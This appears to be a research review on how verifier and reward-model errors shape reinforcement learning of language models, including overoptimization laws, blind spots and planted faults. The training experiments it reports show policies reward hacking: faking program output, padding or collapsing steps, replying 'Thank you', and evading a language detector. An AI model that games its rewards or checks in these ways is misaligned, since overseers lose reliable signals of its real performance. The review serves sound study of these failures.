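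In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) saw the false-acceptance rate climb this way when they made an arithmetic checker accept answers close to the right one. The rate rose to nearly 100% by about step 50, and learning stalled. A checker that accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer started with a lower false-acceptance rate but led to worse results. Measuring *J* before training therefore can't reliably show which verifier is safer.

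Not every repeated mistake spreads like this. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) found no increase in false acceptances when the rewards came from ordinary incomplete test suites.

*J* can also fall without any trick if a stronger policy makes errors that are harder to spot. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, cites a verifier that rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% from a stronger one. If the verifier accepted 90% of right answers from both, *J* would fall from 0.58 to 0.07. This comparison used separate models, so it doesn't show how far *J* falls during a single training run.

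If *J* changes, Rad and colleagues' equation still gives the direction of learning at each moment, but it doesn't predict how *J* will change. Their experiments kept the error rates fixed. Gupta and Joshi found no theory of GRPO that covers errors a policy can learn to exploit.

### Pushing a score too far

Reward models give graded scores, so a policy can keep raising its score long after its answers have stopped improving. Overoptimization means pushing a score so far that the quality it is supposed to measure falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton were the first to carefully measure how this happens, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022).

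Tracking true quality would have required a great many human ratings, so Gao and colleagues used a reward model with six billion parameters in place of people. This "gold" model labeled the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs. The researchers used these labels to train and check proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a policy against each proxy and measured the gold score, which rose at first and later fell, even as the proxy score kept rising.

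They measured the amount of optimization with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which describes how far a policy's outputs have shifted from those of the original policy. It is the natural logarithm of how many times more likely each output has become, averaged over the new policy's outputs, and it is zero if nothing has changed. For best-of-*n*, which keeps whichever of *n* attempts the proxy scores highest, they used the formula log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, which gives about 1.8 for 16 attempts and 5.9 for 1,000.

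Let *k* be the square root of the KL divergence. Gao and colleagues found that these formulas fitted the change in gold score:

- best-of-*n*: *k*(*α* − *βk*)
- reinforcement learning: *k*(*α* − *β* log *k*)

The constants *α* and *β* depend on the reward model and the method. Roughly, *α* describes how quickly the gold score rises at first, and *β* describes how strongly the proxy's faults later lower it.

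The best-of-*n* curve peaks at *k* = *α*/(2*β*) and returns to its starting height at twice that distance. With invented values of *α* = 1 and *β* = 0.2, the peak is at *k* = 2.5, or about 1,400 attempts. Halving *β* moves the peak to *k* = 5, which would take about 200 billion attempts, so in practice a developer would never reach the decline. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at *k* = e^(*α*/*β* − 1).

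Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula using data from up to 1,000 attempts, and it then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller *β*, so the gold score peaked later and higher. A larger policy gained less from optimization, but its gold score peaked at almost the same *k*. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train on comparisons directly, without a separate reward model.

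### Which errors make the true score fall?

A score can be wrong without doing any harm. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, gives the simple example of a proxy that equals the true reward plus a constant. Every score is wrong, perhaps by a lot, but the proxy still ranks all the outputs correctly, so best-of-*n* makes the same choices as it would with the true reward. GRPO is also unaffected, because it subtracts the group average from each score, which cancels the constant.

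Random noise in the scores needn't cause a decline either. Suppose the proxy is the true reward plus independent noise, and the reward and the noise both follow bell curves with the same variance. An output that scores two points above average is, on average, one point better. The policy improves half as much as its score does, but higher-scoring outputs are still better on average.

The true score can fall only if the proxy overrates some of the outputs that optimization favors. Gao and colleagues suspected, but did not directly test, that this happened when the policy began producing outputs unlike those the proxy had been trained on. For example, a reward model might learn that longer answers are better and keep rewarding length after it stops helping.

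Wahi uses an imaginary task with five possible outputs to show how much the result depends on which outputs the proxy overrates. One proxy overrates two rare, poor outputs, and the other overrates the most common output, which is worthless. The table gives the average true reward under best-of-*n*, calculated from Wahi's values.

| Attempts | Proxy overrates rare outputs | Proxy overrates the most common output |
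|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 0.48 | 0.18 |
| 8 | 0.68 | 0.00 |
| 1,000 | 0.10 | 0.00 |

Stopping early can't prevent the loss from the common output, which does harm immediately, whereas the rare outputs do little harm until there are enough attempts to find them. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) reaches a related conclusion that, for tasks with right and wrong answers, best-of-*n* can keep improving if right answers dominate the very highest scores.

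Limiting *k* does limit how much the proxy's overestimate can grow. If the proxy's errors all lie within a range of width *w*, the average overestimate can change by at most *wk*/√2. If the error is constant, *w* is zero and the overestimate can't change. If the proxy and true reward both run from 0 to 1, *w* is at most 2, so a policy with a *k* of 0.1 can add no more than 0.14 to the overestimate. But this limits only the gap between the proxy score and the true reward, and the true reward can still fall while the gap stays within the limit.

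### How much optimization the data can support

Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons made a proxy safer to optimize, but they had no clean formula for the effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive one for the largest possible gain in true reward. Let *M* be the number of comparisons and *K* the KL divergence allowed, which is *k*². If the true rewards of possible responses follow a bell curve with standard deviation *s*, and a fraction *ρ* of those responses suits any given prompt, then

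gain ≤ *s* · √(2 · min(*K*, log(1 + 2*ρM*))).

The smaller of the two terms in the brackets sets the limit. When *K* is small, the limit rises in proportion to *k*. Once *K* exceeds the logarithm of the amount of relevant data, more optimization can't raise the limit. The logarithm appears because the best of *m* random draws from a bell curve is about √(2 log *m*) standard deviations above the average. *M* comparisons cover at most 2*M* responses, and on average no more than 2*ρM* suit a particular prompt.

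The formula implies that extra data brings steeply diminishing returns. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √(log *M*) by only about 40%. Developers can also use the formula to decide how far to optimize, by letting *K* grow with log *M*. Ten times as many comparisons would justify adding at most about 2.3 to *K*, which in best-of-*n* means roughly ten times as many attempts.

Aouad and colleagues tested the prediction with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained each size of proxy on different numbers of comparisons and recorded the highest gold score it reached with up to 8,192 attempts. With noise-free labels, a formula based on √(log *M*) explained between 97% and 99% of the variation. For the smallest proxy, log *M* fitted almost as well, so those results can't distinguish the two formulas. For the larger proxies, √(log *M*) fitted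 better.

The revision describes the height of the peak better than the decline after it. The proof that gains of this order are possible uses as its proxy the best estimate of the true reward that the data allow. Optimizing such an estimate further can't lower the expected true reward, so the gain levels off instead of falling. By this account, a decline comes from a reward model that estimates the true reward less accurately than its data allow. Aouad and colleagues chose among existing responses or reweighted them, and did not train a policy or test human preferences.

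### What would break the overoptimization curves?

The curves already account for the proxy becoming less accurate as the policy moves away from its starting point. But they rest on the assumptions that the proxy itself stays the same and that the decline seen so far continues smoothly. Gao and colleagues warn that a policy capable of deliberately manipulating its reward model might not follow this pattern. The gold model may also differ from what people want, and the curves don't include any harm from that difference.

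The distance *k* isn't a universal measure of risk either. Reinforcement learning moved the policy much further than best-of-*n* for the same change in gold score, so a safe value of *k* for one method is a poor guide to what is safe for the other.

Retraining the reward model on the policy's new outputs would change the curve. Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting reinforcement learning into *j* equal stages, each with a fresh reward model, gives

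*k*(*α* − *β* log *k* + *β* log *j*).

The extra term, *βk* log *j*, is the benefit of replacing the proxy before the policy moves too far from the proxy's training data. The calculation assumes that *α* and *β* are the same for every new reward model and that the distances add up across stages. The paper does not test either assumption with repeated retraining.

### Errors that survive every round of correction

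A verifier may have a blind region, a set of errors it always accepts. *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju, 2026) models what happens to these errors when a small student model learns from its rejected answers. In each round, the student answers some questions and a verifier accepts or rejects each answer. A stronger teacher model replaces the rejected answers, and the student trains on the replacements.

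Let *v* be the share of all answers that are wrong and visible to the verifier, and *b* the share that are wrong but fall in the blind region. After each round,

new *v* = (1 − *c*)·*v*

new *b* = *b* − *g·c·v* + *a·b*.

Here *c* is the share of visible errors that training removes. The spillover rate *g* is how much learning from visible errors also reduces blind ones. The reinforcement rate *a* is zero if the student trains only on corrections, and positive in self-training, where the student also trains on its own accepted answers, including wrong ones.

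Suppose 40% of the student's answers are wrong and the verifier misses 30% of them, so that *v* is 28% and *b* is 12%. The table shows both kinds of error when each round removes half of the visible ones. The last two columns use a spillover rate of 0.2, and self-training adds a reinforcement rate of 0.1.

| Round | Visible errors | Blind errors, no spillover | Blind errors, with spillover | Blind errors, with spillover and self-training |
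|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 28.0% | 12.0% | 12.0% | 12.0% |
| 1 | 14.0% | 12.0% | 9.2% | 10.4% |
| 2 | 7.0% | 12.0% | 7.8% | 10.0% |
| 3 | 3.5% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 10.3% |
| 4 | 1.8% | 12.0% | 6.8% | 11.0% |

Without spillover, blind errors never change, because no correction involves them. Spillover reduces them by at most *g* times the original share of visible errors, which leaves at least 6.4% here. Self-training can reverse this reduction, because spillover fades as visible errors run out while reinforcement continues, so blind errors eventually start to grow. In the equations they then grow without limit, which is impossible for a share of answers, so the model can only describe the early rounds of self-training.

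The error rates of a fixed verifier also change. Without spillover, it accepts 30% of wrong answers at the start and 77% after three rounds, because most of the remaining errors are ones it can't detect. If it accepts 90% of right answers throughout, *J* falls from 0.6 to about 0.13. It also rejects fewer answers each round, which a developer could easily mistake for the student becoming reliable.

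### Testing the blind-region model

Rajput and colleagues simulated this process with a simple classification task. The verifier accepted every answer within a fixed region, and the teacher always gave the right answer. They ran eight rounds of training and repeated the simulation 20 times.

At the start, 33% of all answers were wrong but accepted. That share fell to 25% when the student trained on corrections, and to 30% with self-training. The verifier's own estimate of the error rate was about 5% in both cases. Self-training therefore slowed the improvement but did not make blind errors more common than at the start, as the model allows.

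The surviving errors are weak evidence for the model, because the simulation excluded blind errors from the corrections by design. The size of the spillover is more informative because the design did not fix it, and it was large, with a fitted rate of about 0.83. The blind region had only a small effect on the student's overall ability. After training only on corrections, the student was wrong 30.4% of the time, compared with 28.3% with a perfect verifier.

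Rajput and colleagues could not confirm the predicted floor with real language models, because training on corrections made their students worse. In one run, a seven-billion-parameter student answered arithmetic problems, and a teacher replaced the rejected answers. The true error rate after replacement ranged from 14% to 32%, while the verifier's estimate stayed near 3%. This is direct evidence that the verifier missed errors, but it does not show that a student improves until only the errors it cannot detect remain.

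In the simulation, using four verifiers with different blind regions reduced accepted errors from 25% to 14%, while checking 40% of answers at random reduced them only to 22%. Real verifiers' blind regions may overlap too much to match this. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading models, acting as judges, provided about as much information as two independent votes.

### When the blind region moves

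The model assumes that the blind region stays fixed while the student learns. In a real system, the errors a verifier misses depend on how the student presents its answers, and training can change how it presents them. Rajput and colleagues had one verifier check arithmetic answers from students of different sizes. It accepted 12% of the wrong answers from a student with 0.5 billion parameters and 55% of those from a student with 14 billion. If a student's errors become similarly convincing as it improves, some visible errors will move into the blind region, and the true floor will be higher than the model predicts.

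The floor could also be lower, for example if new training data teaches a general skill that fixes many blind errors at once. The equations represent this with a constant spillover rate, but the rate need not stay the same from round to round. The model also assumes that the mix of questions never changes, although new kinds of questions would change both shares of errors. Finally, it assumes that the teacher's mistakes become negligible. A teacher that shares the verifier's blind region can add new errors to the training data that the verifier won't catch.

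## Training experiments with reward models and verifiers

The mathematical models predict that a verifier's random mistakes mostly slow learning, while mistakes that a policy can learn to trigger may make the policy worse. Results from training experiments mostly match these predictions. In their October 2026 survey of verifier errors, Gupta and Joshi conclude that the harm depends less on how often a verifier errs than on whether the policy can find an error and trigger it repeatedly.

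The survey covers studies that measured, analysed, exploited or reduced errors in an automatically computed reward. Candidates came from a search of three online indexes for work published up to September 2026 and from the reference lists of four initial studies. Titles and abstracts were screened first, and the remaining candidates were read in full. The studies used different models and training budgets, so the survey compares the direction of their results and gives no average effect. Its distinction between random and systematic errors comes from Egashira and colleagues, whose paper was one of the four initial studies. The survey therefore shows that many other results fit this distinction, but it isn't an independent source for it.

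Training on a flawed verifier can make true performance fall while the reward rises. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) call this "reward hacking" in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*. The reward can also rise while true performance stays the same, in which case the reward is misleading but the agent is no worse. An experiment can tell these cases apart only if it also measures performance with a better check than the one used in training.

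### Delay, plateau and collapse

Egashira and colleagues trained two models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A program can compute every answer, so they could add chosen faults to a correct verifier and still measure true accuracy. The table shows the percentage of new problems each model answered correctly after 500 training steps.

| Fault added to the verifier | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
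|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Accepts a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects a random 50% of right answers | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Rejects right answers that use a common formatting mark | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Accepts wrong answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

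Random errors and false rejections mainly delayed learning, but the delay could still reduce final performance. OLMo finished 13.5 points lower when the verifier rejected half of its right answers at random.

Accuracy improved with "Certainly" and with near misses, then plateaued once almost every answer earned the reward. The untrained models scored 20.6% and 16.2% when sampled as in training, but 53.3% and 28.3% with less random sampling, so some of the improvement may come from answering less randomly.

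Accuracy collapsed when the word was "python". The models wrote a Python program instead of just inserting the word, and they made up its output because they could not run it. The verifier rewarded these answers every time, so training replaced working arithmetic with invented results.

To find out what separates a plateau from a collapse, Egashira and colleagues trained OLMo about 60 times, each time with a different three-word phrase as the trigger. The outcome depended on how common the phrase was before training, and on whether answers containing it were better or worse than the model's other answers to the same question.

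| Phrase that earns the reward | Share of answers containing it before training | Quality of those answers | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | Worse than average | 2% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | Worse than average | 89% |
| "to the result" | 12.1% | Better than average | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | Better than average | 72% |

The phrase "Reason step by" appeared in answers that repeated the instructions, and training made the model repeat them endlessly. "Let me verify" also appeared in worse answers, but it was rarer and disappeared as correct answers became more common. A verifier that wrongly accepted about one answer in eight could therefore ruin the model, while one that accepted half of all wrong answers at random lowered its score by 6 points.

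The error rate still matters for a given trigger. When the verifier accepted answers containing "python" only 80% of the time, learning was slow but accuracy did not fully collapse. At 50%, the models no longer exploited the fault.

Policies can also learn to avoid false rejections. In an extreme test, the verifier rejected every answer written in English, so at first it rejected nearly everything. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to get past the language detector by adding repetitive words. Accuracy recovered in both cases, but the new answers would probably not be an improvement for an English-speaking user.

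When one training step in ten used a correct verifier, runs that had plateaued were only delayed. Preventing the "python" collapse required a correct verifier on every second step. Even then, the models usually kept the trigger and learned to combine it with correct answers. The same three kinds of outcome appeared with other random seeds and with a 32-billion-parameter version of OLMo.

### Natural errors, and a heavy reliance on one model family

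Egashira and colleagues planted the faults they studied, but some existing judges fail in the same way. Gupta and Joshi cite two examples. In an experiment by Zhao and colleagues, a language model judge tended to accept empty openings, and after training, 94% of the policy's outputs were the words "Thought Process:". In an experiment by Li and colleagues, five of ten training runs on competition mathematics collapsed, mostly because the judge accepted empty answers.

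Random errors did much less damage in a study by Lv and colleagues, also covered by the survey. Qwen2.5-7B rose from 4.8% to 72.0% on the MATH-500 test even though the verifier gave reversed verdicts on 40% of the questions, compared with 75.9% when the verdicts were correct. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when the verdicts were reversed on 30% of the questions, although *J* was still 0.4 and the simple model therefore predicts slower learning rather than collapse.

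This difference matters because 44 of the 46 surveyed studies that trained a policy used a Qwen model. Most of the tasks were mathematical, few of the policies had more than 32 billion parameters, and several central results come from a single training run.

Qwen models can also improve with rewards that contain no information. Gupta and Joshi describe work by Shao and colleagues in which random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo models gained little or got worse. One possible reason is that Qwen had already seen the test. Given the first 60% of each problem, it could complete 54.6% of them, while Llama could complete 3.8%. Other researchers attribute the gains to the training algorithm or the model's general strength. Whatever the cause, a gain by a Qwen model on an old mathematics test is weak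 evidence that the model learned anything from the verdicts, and its tolerance of noisy verdicts may not extend to other models.

### Training on incomplete tests

*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, an experiment from July 2026, studied a naturally occurring fault in the tests for MBPP, a set of short Python exercises. Each exercise has about three tests, and some wrong programs pass them. A later project added about 105 tests per exercise. The experiment kept the model, the 250 training exercises and the amount of computation the same, and changed only which tests determined the reward.

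The author preregistered the main analysis, fixing the questions and criteria before collecting the data. Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B was trained five times with each set of tests, for 400 steps per run. The author then repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B and Llama-3.2-1B, again under a plan fixed in advance. The extra tests determined the final score on 292 other exercises.

The original tests were weak and inflated Qwen's training reward, which they gave 8.4 percentage points more often than the extra tests did. But true performance did not fall measurably. The model trained on the original tests scored only 0.2 points lower on the new exercises, with a one-sided 95% upper bound of 0.75 points on the loss. The largest acceptable loss, set in advance, was 1.5 points, and the upper bounds for all three models were below it.

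Training did not make the models better at exploiting the weak tests either. The share of Qwen's rewarded programs that failed the extra tests was 14.5% in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last, a difference well within chance. The share stayed flat for Llama and fell slightly for DeepSeek, and it did not grow in new 800-step runs with those two models.

The models probably had no common trick to learn. In Egashira and colleagues' experiment, "Certainly" earned a reward on every question, but a gap in one exercise's tests usually helps only with that exercise. On the exercise with the most persistent errors, the author found 55 wrong programs that had earned a reward, and all 55 were different. The untrained models already made most of the same errors. When a right program and a wrong one both passed, they received the same reward, so the reward did not favor the wrong one.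 However, in 12% to 14% of the groups where any program passed, every program that passed failed the extra tests. Training could have amplified errors in those groups, but the experiment detected no increase in errors.

In a detailed check of Qwen's results, 48% of the rewarded programs that failed the extra tests were actually wrong. Many of the others failed because the extra tests were faulty. The figure was 69% in the first version of the check and fell as the author found more of these faults.

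The experiment leaves several questions open:

- **Size of the effect.** Training improved Qwen by only about 2 points on the new exercises with either set of tests. A loss of 0.75 points would be about a third of that gain, so the weak tests may have wasted a meaningful part of the training.
- **Longer training.** The 800-step runs could have detected a modest rise in exploitation by DeepSeek, but would have missed a four-point rise by Llama about 63% of the time.
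- **Exercises with weak tests.** On new exercises whose original tests were weak, Qwen did 1.6 points worse after training on the original tests, while DeepSeek did 1.4 points better. Neither result is reliable.
- **Larger models.** All three models were small, and a more capable policy might find a trick that works across exercises.

A check that needed little compute found most of the weak tests before training. The author took 16 programs per exercise from the untrained Qwen model and flagged the exercises where programs passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. During training, 46% of the rewarded programs on the flagged exercises failed the extra tests, compared with 2% on the others. Repairing the tests for 18 exercises would remove about half of the rewards given to programs that fail the extra tests.

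### How scoring each step can reward padding

A process reward model scores each step of a solution instead of only the final answer. This can show the policy where it went wrong, but it also lets the number and style of the steps affect the reward.

The usual method in reinforcement learning credits each step with its own score plus the scores of all later steps. If every step scores 0.5, a ten-step solution gets 5 points and a twenty-step version of the same solution gets 10. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) found that this method made training collapse at training step 25. Their reward model gave high scores to steps that planned the solution and low scores to faulty calculations, so the policy learned to plan without solving anything. By training step 80, average accuracy on five mathematics tests had fallen to about 30%, from 39.5% before training.

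They then scored each solution by its worst step. Extra steps can't raise this score, and the ten-step and twenty-step solutions both earn 0.5. The best version of the policy reached about 48%, the same as a policy rewarded for correct final answers. (The published average is 49.3%, but the five scores listed average 48.3%.) It also needed only about 30% as many training steps to reach the same accuracy on one of the tests.

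The policy eventually exploited this rule too. Around step 270, the reward kept rising while the share of correct answers fell sharply. The policy had begun to reply "Thank you" or to output nothing. The reward model scored each step without information about whether more steps would follow, and it did not mark these replies as errors.

Checking final answers on a tenth of the problems prevented this failure and raised the average to 53.3%. Almost all of the extra gain came from one test of 40 problems, where the policy solved nine more. But adding the checked answers also raised the scores of two other Qwen models by 2 and 3 points.

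Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025), in *ScalePRM*, found that policies exploited different reward formulas in opposite ways. One formula based 40% of the reward on the share of steps judged correct, and the policy learned to split correct steps into smaller ones. A solution with four correct steps and one wrong one scores 80% on that measure, but splitting each correct step into four raises the score to 94% (16 of 17) without fixing the mistake. Another formula divided the step rewards by the number of steps, and the policy learned to put the whole solution into a single step.

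| How the formula used the steps | What the policy learned to do | What helped |
|---|---|---|
| Added up their scores | Plan at length without solving | Scoring by the worst step |
| Rewarded the share judged correct | Split work into tiny steps | Using only the final verdict, or penalising extra steps |
| Divided the reward by their number | Write the solution as one step | Penalising too few steps |
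| Scored by the worst step | Write "Thank you" or nothing | Checking some final answers |

In another case, the policy ended its answer with an unrelated problem that it had already solved. The reward model graded the added problem and gave full marks, while accuracy on the real task fell almost to zero. Strict format rules prevented this. More generally, penalising a model for text that a monitor reads can make that text less informative.

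Step scores caused a similar problem outside mathematics in *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026), which trained a video-editing agent. The agent earned step rewards for behaviour such as inspecting the footage and reflecting on it. After update 30, the step reward rose while the reward for the finished edit fell. The agent kept gathering evidence and often stopped before committing to a result. Reducing the weight of the step reward to zero between updates 20 and 30 solved the problem, but the agent then scored 0.568, barely above the 0.559 of an agent trained only on finished edits.

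### Learned rewards that improved training

Rahman and colleagues also produced one of the better results for learned rewards. They had a 32-billion-parameter model judge every step of many solutions 16 times, without access to the correct answers. They then trained a smaller reward model on the majority vote for each step. One version of this reward model gave only verdicts, while another wrote out its reasons before judging each step. The table shows the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on six mathematics tests after training with each reward.

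| Reward | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 34.5% |
| Correct final answers | 43.9% |
| Reward model that gives only verdicts | 44.1% |
| Reward model that writes reasons first | 47.4% |

Training with the reward model that wrote reasons worked better than training with the answer key. This may be because a step-by-step judge can reject solutions that reach the right number through bad reasoning, while a check of the final answer rewards them. The reward model had also learned from a model several times larger than the policy, and may have passed on some of that model's knowledge. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations. Random rewards produced no improvement in this set-up, so Qwen's tendency to improve with any reward can't explain the gain.

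It is unclear how much writing reasons helps. The gain is 3.3 points in the table but 7.1 points in a separate comparison on three of the tests, where the verdict-only version scores much lower than its main results on those tests would imply.

The version that wrote reasons scored slightly lower on a standard test of finding errors (65.7 against 67.5) but trained the better policy. Gupta and Joshi report the same mismatch in another study, where a judge that used checklists was less accurate than specialised reward models but produced better policies. Accuracy is still a rough guide. In a further study, judges that were right at most 81% of the time left a policy worse than it started, while those that were right at least 92% of the time improved it.

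Rahman and colleagues trained the policy using only the final verdict, so it never received the written reasons. There is less evidence on training with the text of critiques. Jin and colleagues' distillation experiment, described earlier, preserved some of the benefit of a weak model's critiques, but it also relied on correct answers.

Learned judges are riskier on tasks without a single right answer. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which Mahmoud and colleagues trained policies to satisfy lists of criteria for medical answers. With a weak judge, the share of newly credited criteria that the answers didn't meet grew from 39% to 65% during training. With a strong judge, the share did not grow. Even so, judges who didn't see the criteria preferred the original model's answers on 78% of prompts. The criteria must have missed much of what made an answer good, and a more accurate judge could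 not fix that.

### Training on a model's own verdicts

A model can also judge its own answers during training. In majority voting, it answers each question several times, and training rewards the answers that match the most common one. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, trained Qwen3-1.7B this way on about 17,000 mathematics problems. At first it matched or beat a model trained on the correct answers, but then its accuracy fell while the reward kept rising. The researchers tried many settings and four other rewards based on the model's confidence, and nearly all eventually failed. Even the most stable settings collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the problems.

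The early gains are less surprising because the rewards can be mostly right even when the majority answer is usually wrong. In an earlier study that Gupta and Joshi cite, only 37% of the majority answers were correct at the start, but 92% of the rewards were correct. Wrong answers tend to differ from one another, so most of them don't match a wrong majority answer and correctly receive no reward.

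Training then makes the majority answer more common, whether or not it is right. In He and colleagues' analysis, one complete update multiplies the odds of the majority answer by e^(1/*β*), where *β* is the strength of the penalty for changing the policy. With *β* = 1, a majority answer that the model gives 40% of the time rises to 64% after one update, 83% after two and 93% after three. Real updates move the odds in the same direction, but by less. He and colleagues also trained on 25 problems one at a time, using a related reward for confidence. On 22 of them, the model just became more certain of its original answer.

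Whether training collapsed depended on the number of problems. After 600 steps, models trained on 128 problems or fewer were stable, while those trained on 512 or more had collapsed. He et al. suggest that a model can memorise its answers to a few problems without otherwise changing much. Training directly on the 40 problems of one mathematics contest also worked, and improved results on a second contest.

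A further test used 32 problems on which the majority answer was nearly always wrong. The model learned those wrong answers but still improved on both contests. Greater confidence may have helped it on other problems where its preferred answer was right. As with random rewards, an improvement doesn't show that the verdicts were correct.

The starting model also mattered. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed by step 40 and Qwen2.5-1.5B by step 200. Another 1.5B model, which had already been trained on a stronger reasoning model's solutions, received correct rewards more than 80% of the time throughout.

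Rahman and colleagues saw the same kind of collapse with a seven-billion-parameter policy. After 150 steps of majority voting, it had learned to give identical wrong answers to earn the maximum reward. Majority voting had worked well when the team used it to prepare data for the reward model, but those votes came from a larger model judging a fixed set of solutions, so the policy could not influence them.

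Average accuracy can hide some of the damage. In a study by Lin and colleagues, which Gupta and Joshi summarise, training by majority vote made models lose the ability to solve 21.6% of the problems and gain it for only 0.7%, while average accuracy stayed the same or rose.

A small amount of outside checking helps a lot. One method in the survey rewards the majority answer only if a proof checker confirms it. One model trained this way averaged 35.4 across nine tests, compared with 35.6 when trained on correct answers. In another study, obtaining the correct answers to 20% of the problems prevented collapse, but only when the researchers chose the problems carefully instead of at random.

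He and colleagues also found a task, Countdown, on which a model could train on its own verdicts without this decline. The model combined given numbers into an expression meant to reach a target, then judged whether it did. Around step 200, its verdicts became less accurate as the policy started to exploit them, but they recovered, and true accuracy continued to rise. A version of Qwen3-1.7B trained to follow instructions improved from just over 60% to more than 80% with either of two wordings of the checking prompt. The base version learned with only one of them. In Countdown, a model that does the arithmetic properly can reject a wrong answer however common it is, whereas majority voting rewards a wrong answer whenever enough attempts agree on it.

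## Evidence from long-running loops and systems in use

Evidence from real work, where critique can run for weeks, is more realistic than evidence from a trial. But it seldom shows what would have happened without the critic, because hardly anyone repeats a whole project without one.

In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) surveyed 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026. They found 871 by searching a preprint server for seven topics, including self-refinement and self-modifying agents, then added 379 on topics the search had covered poorly, such as judges and reward models. Keyword rules sorted the papers into categories, and one person corrected the sorting.

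The survey reports that almost every new system for revising outputs bases its critique on an outside signal, such as running code, retrieving documents or calling a solver, and that papers on purely intrinsic self-correction have become rare. It gives no count for either claim, and both describe what researchers choose to build, not how well those systems work. Researchers may prefer outside signals because the signals help, or because the negative results of 2023 made the alternative look unpromising. The survey also leans towards recent work, with 74% of its papers posted in 2026, and it covers the leading laboratories only through what they publish.

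Chen and colleagues also think systems improve most where the check is soundest. They rank proof checkers first, then tests, then learned judges, and a model's own confidence last. They call this a qualitative pattern, not a measured law. Tasks with a proof checker also differ in other ways from tasks with only a judge, so the check may not explain the whole pattern.

### Rebuilding a game one function at a time

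Decompilation reconstructs a program's source code from the finished program. FanGamesDB's *How a game gets decompiled* (2026) describes the strictest version, in which the new source code must compile to a byte-for-byte copy of the original. Contributors first find the compiler the original developers used. They then replace the game's machine code with readable code one function at a time. They compile each draft and compare it with the original, and the first draft almost never matches.

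Agents can run this comparison automatically, and TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids* gives this as one reason such projects surged in 2026. Lewis (2026), in *Decompiling a Nintendo 64 Game in 84 Days*, reports that the racing game *Snowboard Kids* took 84 days with AI help, while its sequel had taken 596. But Lewis did the sequel first and was much faster by the end of it. Experts also stepped in on about 5% of the changes that produced a match, and Lewis warns against giving AI all the credit.

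A larger, three-month project aimed to make an accurate, stable and complete copy of a popular shooter, according to Heumann (2026) in *500+ Billion Tokens Later*. Tom's Hardware's *Dev used AI agents and more than 500 billion tokens to rebuild* identifies the game as *Call of Duty: Modern Warfare 2* and reports that 83% of the copy's functions now match the original exactly. The others may still work, because different machine code can do the same thing.

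If a project accepts a function only when it matches, the disruption rate *h* is zero, so even a very low recovery rate adds up over months. These projects show that agents can keep improving over a long run with such a check. They don't show how much the agents learned from each mismatch, because nobody ran the same agents on independent attempts and kept the ones that matched. With 500 billion tokens available, repeated attempts alone could explain much of the improvement.

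### Proof checkers and scored programs

A proof checker accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules. Chen and colleagues cite LEAP, which proves theorems in the Lean proof assistant, and KVerus, which verifies programs written in Rust. Both use a checker to guide many rounds of repair, with almost no risk of accepting a false improvement. The survey gives no success rates for either system, with or without the checker's messages. A checker also doesn't test whether the theorem is the one somebody meant to prove, so a system that writes its own theorem statements can still prove the wrong theorem.

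The survey also covers AlphaEvolve, a coding agent from Google. Language models propose changes to a program, an automatic evaluator scores each version, and the search builds on the better ones. AlphaEvolve produced faster code for matrix multiplication and improved the scheduling of work in Google's data centres. These are real gains, but laboratories choose which results to publish, and a list of successes doesn't show how often the method fails or what the same models would have found with a different evaluator.

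Even with a reliable check, a loop can get worse if it overwrites its own progress. The survey describes a study by Lin in which a model trained on coding tasks with a verifiable pass-or-fail reward. Its success rate rose and then fell within the same run, sometimes almost to zero. Training changes the weights behind every answer, including the good ones, while a game project keeps every function that matches. Developers can limit the loss by saving earlier versions of the model and testing them separately.

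### Ten rounds of revision

Without an outside check, a long loop may stop changing anything. The survey summarises the Mirror Loop experiment, in which models from three companies critiqued their own work for ten rounds. The amount of new information in each revision fell by 55%, and a single verification step in the third round reversed the decline. Chen and colleagues take this as evidence that the models were rewording their answers without making progress. But a good draft should also change less over time, and the measure doesn't show whether the answers got better or worse.

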